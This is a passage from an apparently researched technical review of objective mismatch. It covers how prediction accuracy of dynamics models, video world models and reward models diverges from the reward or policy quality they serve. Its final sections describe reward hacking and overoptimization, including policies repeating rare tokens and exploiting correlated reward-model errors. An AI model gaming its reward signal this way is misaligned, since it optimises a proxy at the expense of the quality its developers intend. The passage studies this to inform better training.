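A sign of this failure is that the chosen option performs worse than the component predicted, by a margin that grows as the optimizer searches more options. Testing the component on randomly drawn options won't show this gap, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on those options.

### Shift and compounding

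A dynamics model usually trains on single steps from recorded states. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead has to feed the model its own predictions, so from the second step on, the input already contains an error. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a growth factor $g$ and adds a new error $\varepsilon$. After $n$ steps the total is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}$$

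For a one-step error of 0.01, this gives:

| Growth factor | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

(When $g$ is exactly 1, the sum is $n\varepsilon$.) The growth factor depends partly on the real system. A room with a thermostat soon returns to its set temperature after a small disturbance, while a slight lean in an unsupported pole grows quickly. When the system magnifies small differences, better one-step accuracy helps little. At a growth factor of 1.1, halving the one-step error to 0.005 reduces the error after 50 steps from 11.6 to 5.8, but the error exceeds 11.6 eight steps later.

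Discounting later rewards helps only if it outpaces this growth. Rawat cites a bound by Asadi and colleagues on the resulting value error. The bound is finite only when the discount factor times the growth factor is below 1. With a growth factor of 1.1, a discount factor of 0.9 meets this condition but 0.95 does not. Engineers can also keep the simulated runs short. Rawat reviews tests on simulated robots in which Janner and colleagues found that runs of roughly 5 to 15 steps usually gave the best returns, and that runs much longer than 25 steps were too inaccurate to help.

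One-step training is sound in principle. Wei and colleagues point out that, from a Bayesian point of view, single steps contain all the information that the model and the policy need. However, the planner must then keep track of how uncertain every model parameter is, which is generally intractable.

Acting on a model also changes which states occur in reality, as when a new policy takes the cart-pole to steep tilts that the recorded data don't include. The new data then correct only some of the model's errors. If a travel-time forecaster underestimates the time a slow road takes, the planner sends vans down it, and the next day's data reveal the mistake. But if it overestimates the time for a fast road, no van goes there and the error stays. Rawat describes a general version of this from economics, in which an agent with a misspecified model settles on a wrong model and a poor policy. The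 data it collects never contradict the model, so more of the same data doesn't correct it.

Engineers can recognize the problem when the one-step error on recorded data stays low but the error over long simulated runs climbs, or when the component does worse on data from the deployed system than on its original test set. More data from the new policy helps, while data from the old one mainly improves the model where it was already good. A larger model may lower the one-step error, but it can't remove amplification present in the real system.

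### Why the errors do not cancel

Regret does not cancel across runs the way errors in random directions often cancel in an average. No decision beats the best one available, so regret is never negative, and a system that does badly on some runs cannot make up for it on others. If one model makes the robot reach too far and another makes it fall short, the robot drops the cup both times, even though the average reach may be perfect.

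The mechanisms also bias every training run in the same direction. The variances of $u$ and $v$ are properties of the data, so every component trained on squared error will drop $v$, whatever its random starting point. Every sample contains more open-air movements than movements at the shelf edge, so every fit favors the open-air ones. Averaging the predictions of several models removes only the errors that differ between models, so it leaves these shared errors in place.

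For selection there is a short proof. Let $\hat{V}_i$ be an unbiased estimate of the true value $\mu_i$ of option $i$. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{V}_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i$$

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) similarly shows that when a decision minimizes average cost over past data, its cost on those data is, on average, no higher than its true cost, so any bias is optimistic. If the estimates are unbiased, subtracting the average true value of the chosen option from both sides of the inequality shows that the average disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value, is at least as large as the average regret.

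Compounding is the only case where random signs reduce the total error, and the error still grows large. If the one-step errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01, then at a growth factor of 1.1 per step the error after 50 steps has a standard deviation of 2.6. This is well below the 11.6 that results when every one-step error is 0.01 with the same sign, but it is still about 260 times the standard deviation of a single step's error.

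### How the mechanisms combine

Suppose the cup-carrying robot plans with a model trained on video. The cup takes up few pixels, so the model tends to lose track of it when it is near other objects. As a result, the model predicts a higher reward for the 1% of plans in which the arm sweeps the cup off the shelf than for any sound plan. On a test set of random plans, 99 out of 100 predictions are still good.

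The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it picks an overrated plan whenever one is among the candidates. The chance that at least one candidate is overrated is about 10% with 10 candidates, 63% with 100, and above 99.99% with 1,000. The arm then moves into a part of the shelf that the training data hardly cover, where each prediction is worse than the last. Wei and colleagues describe the same interaction between compounding and selection, in which one-step training makes long predictions inaccurate and policy optimization then exploits the inaccuracies.

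Replacing the 10-plan planner with the 1,000-plan one would make failures near-certain instead of occasional, even with the same model and loss. *Mismatched No More* observes that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. A prediction score computed without the optimizer cannot distinguish these cases.

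## Dynamics models in reinforcement learning: prediction accuracy against reward

In model-based reinforcement learning, researchers can measure both a dynamics model's prediction error and the reward a planner earns using that model. The field therefore has the most direct evidence on how much reducing prediction error improves decisions. The evidence begins with small simulated tasks in 2020 and now extends to models that generate video for robots.

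### Where the reward drops out

Lambert and colleagues ran their experiments with PETS, a method from 2018 that follows the standard loop. On the cart-pole it works as follows:

1. The system pushes the cart at random and records each step as a state, an action and the next state.
2. Training fits a neural network to the recorded steps by maximum likelihood.
3. The planner draws 400 sequences of 25 actions, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the 40 best, draws new sequences that resemble them, and does this for five rounds.
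4. The system takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new state and plans again. After 200 steps the attempt ends, the new records join the old ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 each solve an optimization problem:

$$\text{Training:}\quad \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

$$\text{Control:}\quad \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

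$p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next state that occurred, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $T$ is the planning horizon. The reward $r$ appears only in the control problem, so the training problem gives a step that decides whether the pole falls the same weight as a step that doesn't affect the outcome.

The reward still influences the model indirectly, because the planner's actions determine which states the system visits and so which data the model trains on. On the cart-pole, where the target was the center of the track, the recorded cart positions clustered around the center. When Lambert and colleagues kept the same models but moved the target, performance dropped as the target got farther from the region the data covered. This clustering helps on the original task because it makes the model accurate where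 the controller operates. Runs that began with thousands of extra steps of irrelevant data from random movement learned the cart-pole task more slowly.

### Likelihood against reward in 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 PETS models for the cart-pole and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running. For each model they measured the reward that the planner earned with it, averaged over ten attempts, and the log-likelihood that it gave to three sets of test data. The expert data came from near-perfect attempts. The on-policy data came from the end of a PETS run that had solved the task. The third set covered the whole range of states and actions, with an even grid for the cart-pole and random samples for the half-cheetah. Lambert and colleagues report these correlations between log-likelihood and reward:

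| Test data | Cart-pole: steps | Cart-pole: correlation | Half-cheetah: steps | Half-cheetah: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,400 | 0.59 | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 3,780 | 0.34 | 90,900 | 0.46 |
| Whole range | 16,807 | −0.06 | 200,000 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, a linear fit on likelihood explains only about 35% of the variation in reward. On the cart-pole, the correlation disappears as the test data include more states that a good controller never visits. The even grid, which an engineer might well choose for a thorough test, was the only test set that gave no information about reward. The half-cheetah breaks the pattern because its correlation is lowest on expert data. Lambert and colleagues connect this to early attempts in which the robot got into a position it could not recover from, which split the models into two groups.

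Scoring models by their likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single steps somewhat raised the correlation between likelihood and reward on both tasks. A planner chooses between trajectories, and in a shuffled batch one badly predicted step can dominate the score.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained 50 networks of each of several types on the cart-pole grid and reran the planner after every epoch (one pass through the data). With networks that predict a probability distribution over next states, reward rose to a peak and then declined, while the validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500. The usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest validation loss would therefore have selected one whose reward had already declined. The error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so it could have served as a warning. Networks that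 predict a single next state never reached full performance.

Finally, they tried to build an accurate model that leads to poor control. They took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. Because reward has no usable gradient, they used CMA-ES, a search method that tries many variations and moves toward the ones that score best. They gave higher scores to variations with lower reward and heavily penalized any drop in likelihood. The search lowered the reward to 98, averaged over five attempts, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the planner chose nearly the same pushes with the altered model as with the original, except for a spike around step 25.

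### What the correlations can and cannot establish

Both tasks are simple simulations, and every model was used with the same kind of planner. A more serious limitation is that the correlations pool models from different stages of learning. Likelihood and reward tend to improve together as data accumulate, so pooling the 1,000 cart-pole models can produce a positive correlation even if, among models trained on the same data, the more accurate ones get no more reward. Pooling can also hide a relationship, and the half-cheetah's early failures may have had this effect. Choosing among models trained on the same data requires the correlation within a stage, which the pooled figures do not provide.

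A ceiling on reward also weakens the correlation between likelihood and reward, but harmlessly. A cart-pole controller can earn at most about 180. In one of the learning curves, the median reward reached 180 well before the model's likelihood stopped improving. After that, better likelihood could not raise the reward, and the only loss was the extra training time.

The altered model proves that an accurate model can produce a poor controller. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model, because CMA-ES was searching for low reward, which gradient descent on the likelihood doesn't do. The epoch experiment is better evidence because its networks weren't optimized for low reward, though it covers only the cart-pole.

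### A perfect model may add little

If the remaining prediction error were what held these systems back, removing it should bring a large gain. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with *value expansion*. In this method, the system estimates how good an action is by simulating $H$ steps with the dynamics model and using a learned value function for everything after that. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the estimate is

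$$Q^H(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

One study compared learned dynamics models with the task's own simulator, which makes no prediction errors, on five tasks that included the cart-pole and the half-cheetah. Both produced almost the same learning curves. Performance generally peaked at five simulated steps ($H = 5$), and simulating more, up to 30, either did not help or reduced performance. This was also true with the simulator, so compounding errors cannot explain it. A method that uses recorded sequences of real steps instead of a dynamics model did about as well with far less computation. An extended version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), reached the same conclusion.

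Palenicek and colleagues show that going from an already good learned model to a perfect one brought little improvement, but they do not claim that poor models are harmless. They also left out methods that train a policy on simulated steps as though they were real, where the benefit of a perfect model is obvious.

A planner can also have limits that no dynamics model removes. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced a learned model with the real simulator on sixteen robot-arm tasks to separate the effect of prediction errors from that of the target's distance. It found that a world model gives useful guidance only if the target lies near the end of the planner's predicted trajectory.

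### Recent tests on learned states

Many current dynamics models compress each observation into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and predict how that list changes rather than predicting observations directly. In several 2026 experiments that repeat the comparison of accuracy and reward on such models, higher accuracy came with higher reward in some cases and lower reward in others.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a dynamics model on 872 landings that people had flown in LunarLander, a simple spacecraft simulation. They saved 100 versions during training and used a planner to fly 20 landings with each. In one training run, the average return (smoothed over neighboring versions) peaked at 153 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, although the validation loss kept improving. This closely resembles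 the 2020 cart-pole result. But runs that differed only in random seed improved steadily to the end.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a way to predict the collapse without flying. They screened 108 statistics computed from the models and the recorded data. None passed a test against chance, and the most promising one failed on new runs. Earlier versions of the paper had proposed such a statistic, but they withdrew that claim. Without one, finding the best version took 2,000 test landings, more than twice the number in the training data. That many landings are easy to run on a simulator, but needing them on a real machine would defeat the purpose of learning a model from few trials.

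Prediction accuracy can be a good guide to performance on short tasks but not on longer ones. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a latent model on a navigation task. When the goal was 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as one-step error fell. For more distant goals, the version with the lowest one-step error performed worst. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so accuracy may not explain either ranking.

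Such reversals happen partly because an average error combines errors that can change the planner's choice with errors that can't. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) split the error of latent models into two parts. One part is common to all the action sequences the planner compares, like the 10 minutes that the second travel-time predictor added to both routes. The other part distorts the differences between the sequences. Across four kinds of model and four tasks, the common part made up most of the squared error in 14 of 16 combinations. In six of the 16, correcting only the differences gave the planner a better ranking than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In those six cases, training to lower total error would mainly reduce the common part, although correcting the differences would help the planner more.

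Latent models have a further weakness because training can change the latent space in which the error is measured. If the network maps every observation to the same latent state, the next state is trivial to predict. *VPFlow* (2026) documents such a collapse. Training on latent prediction lowered the error by one to eight orders of magnitude on four datasets, but the success rate improved on none of them. On one it fell from 78.4% to 28.0%, and on another from 79.2% to zero. The system had none of the usual safeguards against collapse, so the result is evidence more of the risk in comparing errors across latent spaces than of how latent models with these safeguards perform.

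The rest of the system also affects how much reward a model yields. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the methods TD-MPC2 and MR.Q had similarly accurate dynamics models, but adding the same planning procedure improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks in one benchmark suite and consistently made MR.Q worse. A good planning procedure can also make up for an unreliable model, so a high success rate is poor evidence that the model ranks actions correctly. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that a latent model's scores for candidate plans were informative but often wrong. On a maze task, the system still reached the goal in 77.1% of attempts with a single plan and 91.0% when it replanned along the way.

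*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested whether the gains from prediction training come from better predictions. Agents deliberately trained to predict the wrong observations made much less accurate predictions, but they kept a substantial part of the gain over agents with no prediction training. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than accurate prediction.

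### Video that looks right

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces image prediction for robots from early systems that predicted pixels, through models that predict latent states, to today's video generators. It distinguishes three abilities: generating plausible futures, correctly predicting how different actions change the future, and making predictions that measurably improve decisions. Large video generators are trained mostly on web video, which contains no robot commands, so they learn plausibility first and do not automatically gain the other two abilities.

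*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested whether such generators help an agent that acts on their predictions. The agent proposes a few plans, and a world model generates a video of each. The agent then scores the videos, carries out the best plan and repeats the process from what it sees next. In most of the tests, the agent was a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The world models included image generators, open video generators such as SVD and Wan2.1, and one commercial generator, Runway Gen4. Zhang and colleagues also trained some of the open generators further on video paired with the actions that produced it.

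The four tasks were recognizing a partly hidden object, finding the spot from which a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. Success rates on three of them were as follows:

| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD with action training | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
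| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% | 36.8% | 44.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 with action training | 60.3% | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1 with action training | 62.6% | 45.1% | not reported |

Every model helped with recognition and navigation, and action training helped further. On question answering, the agent's score rose from 45.7 without a world model to 48.6 with the best one. With the robot arm, no generator improved on the agent alone until it had action training, and the best gain was 2 percentage points, or four of 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to contact between a gripper and an object being harder to predict than how a view changes as a camera moves. A weaker agent gained more with the arm, rising from 24.0% to 44.7% with SVD.

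To compare looks with usefulness, they scored each model's videos with two networks trained to match people's judgments of image quality and beauty. On the recognition task, models with more attractive videos did not reliably lead to more success. A second score, which they call controllability, did rise with success. It measures how closely the predicted frames match the frames the agent sees after taking the action. Controllability in this sense is a form of prediction accuracy, so the result is evidence against scoring a video without checking it against the consequences of the action, but not against using accuracy as a surrogate.

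The evidence is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues show the two relationships as scatter plots. With 551 recognition episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. Runway Gen4, which took only text instructions and had no action training, had the highest success rate on recognition, 64.8%.

In two further comparisons, running the model more often improved results more than adding training data did. Increasing the action data from 400 to 80,000 examples raised Wan2.1's recognition rate from 60.3% to 63.3%. When the agent ran SVD an average of 11 times per episode instead of 3, success rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, with the same model and prediction error. More search helped here, although it made failures nearly certain in an earlier example. The agent compared only two plans at a time, which leaves little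 room for choosing plans that look good only because of the model's mistakes.

### A composite score and its limits

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between video quality and usefulness. They rated 14 models on 16 measures of video quality, using recordings of a simulated two-armed robot, and averaged the results into a single number, EWMScore. The measures range from sharpness and beauty to how closely the robot's arm follows its true path. Seventy human annotators also rated 3,500 of the videos.

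Six of the models were then evaluated in two practical tests on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. In the data test, each model generated 25 example videos per task, a second network inferred the robot's actions from them, and the results were used to train a robot policy. In the planning test, the model predicted the future from a picture and an instruction, and the robot carried out the actions inferred from that prediction.

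| World model | Data: bottle | Data: bell | Planning: bottle | Planning: bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |

For comparison, the same policy trained on real data succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell. Policies trained on bell data from two of the models did slightly better than that 66%, but no model came close when used for planning.

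EWMScore had a correlation of 0.825 with human judgments, 0.600 with success in the data test and 0.360 with success in planning. One would expect this order from objective mismatch, since planning requires a robot to act on the videos, whereas people only watch them. But with results for only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.360 is roughly −0.6 to 0.9. That range includes 0.825, so the data are not enough to establish that the score predicts success in planning worse than it predicts human judgments.

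Shang and colleagues also did not report planning results for the models with the best-looking videos. The commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored 0.66 and 0.68 on image quality, while CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.35. But both commercial models scored only 0.12 on following the robot arm's true path, compared with 0.48 for CtrlWorld. These scores suggest that the commercial models would plan poorly, but none of the three was tested on planning. A model with accurate video can also fail the planning test if the network that infers actions from the video makes mistakes.

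A later group that used the benchmark chose not to report EWMScore because they found that lowering a video's frame rate can sharply raise its motion scores without improving the video. A weak correlation between EWMScore and planning performance may therefore be partly due to EWMScore being a poor measure of video quality.

### Estimating a policy's success rate

Developers can also test a robot policy in a world model instead of the real world. The policy acts, the model generates video of what the robot would see next, and the developers count how often the policy succeeds in that video. The downstream goal here is an accurate success rate, so a model fails if it overstates how often bad policies succeed.

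Shang and colleagues measured the success rates of five versions of one policy, trained on different amounts of data, in a robot simulator and in videos generated by two models. The success rates in CtrlWorld's videos closely followed those in the simulator, while those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5's videos followed them less well. Both models overestimated success throughout.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, made the comparison with a real robot. They ran three policies on four tasks, both on the robot and in the world model, which gave 12 pairs of success rates. The world model received only the first real camera images of each attempt, and the policy then interacted with generated images for about 25 rounds.

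| World model | Correlation with real success | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 12 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for Ctrl-World, 0.2 to 0.9 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.8 to 0.99 for ProWorld. ProWorld clearly outperforms Ctrl-World and probably outperforms Cosmos 3 Nano. Ctrl-World's low figure also depends heavily on the test, because ranking five versions of one policy in a simulator is a narrower problem than ranking different policies across tasks on a real robot.

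Unlike the usual video model, ProWorld predicts the images from several cameras and the resulting robot state together, and feeds both back to the policy. Many robot policies take the robot's joint positions as input as well as camera images. If the world model generates only images, the tester has to fill in the positions some other way, for example by assuming that the robot did exactly what the policy commanded. ProWorld's training loss is the error in the video plus twice the error in the robot state.

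Robot demonstrations mostly show success, so they include few missed grasps, and a model trained on them may generate a video in which an object rises although the gripper never held it. To add failures, Wang and colleagues replayed successful attempts in a physics simulator with the gripper slightly off target, and kept the replays in which the object stayed down. These failures made up 10% of the data they used to adapt the model to the robot and tasks under test.

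Wang and colleagues also found that adding failure data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95 but made the estimates for bad policies more accurate. According to their fitted lines, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time without failure data and 19% with it. Estimated success rates can therefore be wrong even when the correlation is 0.95. A developer can be more confident using ProWorld to compare policies than to decide whether one is good enough to deploy.

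Since ProWorld reached 0.93 without the failure data, most of its lead must come from something else. Possible sources include the predicted robot state, about 6,500 hours of robot data, and a round of training on recordings from the robot and tasks under test. Wang and colleagues measured how several design choices affected video and state accuracy, but not how they affected agreement with real success rates, so the main cause is still unknown.

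On WorldArena's measures, ProWorld ranked fifth of six models in image quality but first in how accurately the robot's arm moved. Its training loss is still a prediction loss with no reward term, but the model predicts quantities that the policy needs and trains on data that include failures. Better choices of what to predict and which data to train on can therefore reduce some of the mismatch between prediction accuracy and reward, even without changing the loss to reflect value or reward.

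The high correlation holds for policies that were developed without ProWorld. If developers trained a policy to succeed in ProWorld's videos, training would favor any behavior that the model wrongly shows as a success. One policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 19% of the time in the videos, which suggests that such errors remain. Wang and colleagues did not test training policies this way.

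## Reward models: ranking accuracy against the policy they train

The usual loss for a dynamics model leaves out reward. A reward model predicts reward directly, but its training objective still differs from its downstream use. Developers train and test it on how well it ranks recorded responses, then use its scores to push a language model toward responses that nobody has ranked.

### From preference pairs to a policy

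*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from preference pairs. A person or an AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number, learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, use the standard loss:

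$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $r_\theta$ the learned score. This is the logistic loss from classification, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. It equals 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.31 when the chosen response scores one point lower. Minimizing it fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. In that model, people prefer a response that scores one point higher 73% of the time.

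Developers then train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. The prompt is the state and a whole response is the action. A training algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the KL term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$. *Best-of-N sampling* uses the reward model without changing the policy. It generates $N$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

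When developers train the reward model, it is the component and the pairwise loss is the surrogate. Once policy training begins, the learned score becomes a second surrogate, for response quality, which is the downstream goal. PPO or best-of-N sampling is the downstream optimizer.

In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra extended the term "objective mismatch" from dynamics models to RLHF. They argue that in RLHF the mismatch can arise in three places instead of one: between the reward model and the policy, between the reward model and the final evaluations, and between the policy and those evaluations. Engineers commonly assume that a policy is improving as long as its reward is rising, but this requires all three pairs to be aligned. As a sign that they sometimes aren't, the paper cites a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently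 because it confused stopping a program with killing a living thing. The paper does not measure how large the mismatch is.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the "gold" reward, a stand-in for true human preferences, and the other nine served as proxies for it. For each pairing, they compared how much the gold reward rose when they optimized a policy against the proxy with how much it rose when they optimized against the gold model.

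Accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.64 under PPO, but proxy reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The most informative test pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N sampling and with a good one for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so most of the responses the reward model has to rank are already good.

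The 90 pairings all reuse the same ten models, which differed only in their label noise. Reward models in practice differ in many other ways, so these correlations may not carry over to them.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy counts how many pairs are in the right order and ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that policy training depends on both. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the learned scores over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt:

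$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right]$$

If this is small, the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, and training has little reason to prefer one over another.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and two reward models score them from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
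| Reward model 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 of 6 |

Reward model 1 ranks every pair correctly, but almost all of its reward range separates D from the other three. Reward model 2 ranks every pair correctly except B and C. A skilled policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never gives D. A poor policy gives D half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number $\theta_y$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Policy-gradient training without a KL penalty then changes $\theta_y$ at the rate

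$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The rate at which true quality rises at the start of training follows from this:

| | Skilled policy: variance | Skilled policy: rise in quality | Poor policy: variance | Poor policy: rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.00007 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 0.038 |

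Neither reward model is better for both policies. The skilled policy improves about 27 times faster with the less accurate one. The poor policy improves faster with reward model 1, the more accurate one, because the policy often gives D and reward model 1 separates D sharply from everything else.

The size of the gaps doesn't matter in best-of-N sampling. If the skilled policy writes two responses and the reward model picks one, the average quality is 0.80 with reward model 1 and 0.76 with reward model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

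Their main theorem concerns policies that write a response token by token, as language models do. The time needed to raise the expected reward, learned or true, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training. For the simple policies in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model scores one very good response much higher than all others.

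The theorem assumes exact gradients, very small steps, and training on unmodified scores. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by their spread. In the example above, this would make reward model 1 the faster one for training the skilled policy too. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their conclusions held in experiments with GRPO.

In their main experiment, an existing reward model stood in for true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models, and built a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same overall scale, then used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. These are the values for four of the reward models and for the true reward:

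| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

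The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward improved the policy less than one of the learned models did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and they note that the relationship differs in other collections of reward models.

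The advantage of high variance is speed. With long enough training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. High variance also doesn't help without accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own score, but that gain did not carry over to the true reward. The best of the four models differed between policies, as in the small example.

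### One benchmark score, two uses

Malik and colleagues found the same split between best-of-N sampling and policy training on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished and written by real chatbot users. In most of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

In the best-of-N sampling experiment, one language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, which covered mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then picked a response. A reward model's average score on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its picks. A developer can reasonably use the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling.

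The PPO experiments used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, matching the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs. In this range, the benchmark's failure to predict policy performance is harmless, because any of these reward models would have worked.

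However, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues trace this to *lineage*, the model each reward model was built from. Training worked when the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy. Results dropped sharply when it came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though that model and the Tulu policy share a base model and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

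It is still unclear why lineage matters so much. One possible reason is that reward variance depends on the policy, but these experiments did not test that. Shared lineage may also have a drawback. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make correlated errors. This suggests that a policy with that pretraining could exploit its reward model's errors, but the studies that found the correlation did not test this.

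### Overoptimization

As a policy trains against a reward model, the policy's true quality usually rises at first and later falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because doing so happens to raise the score.

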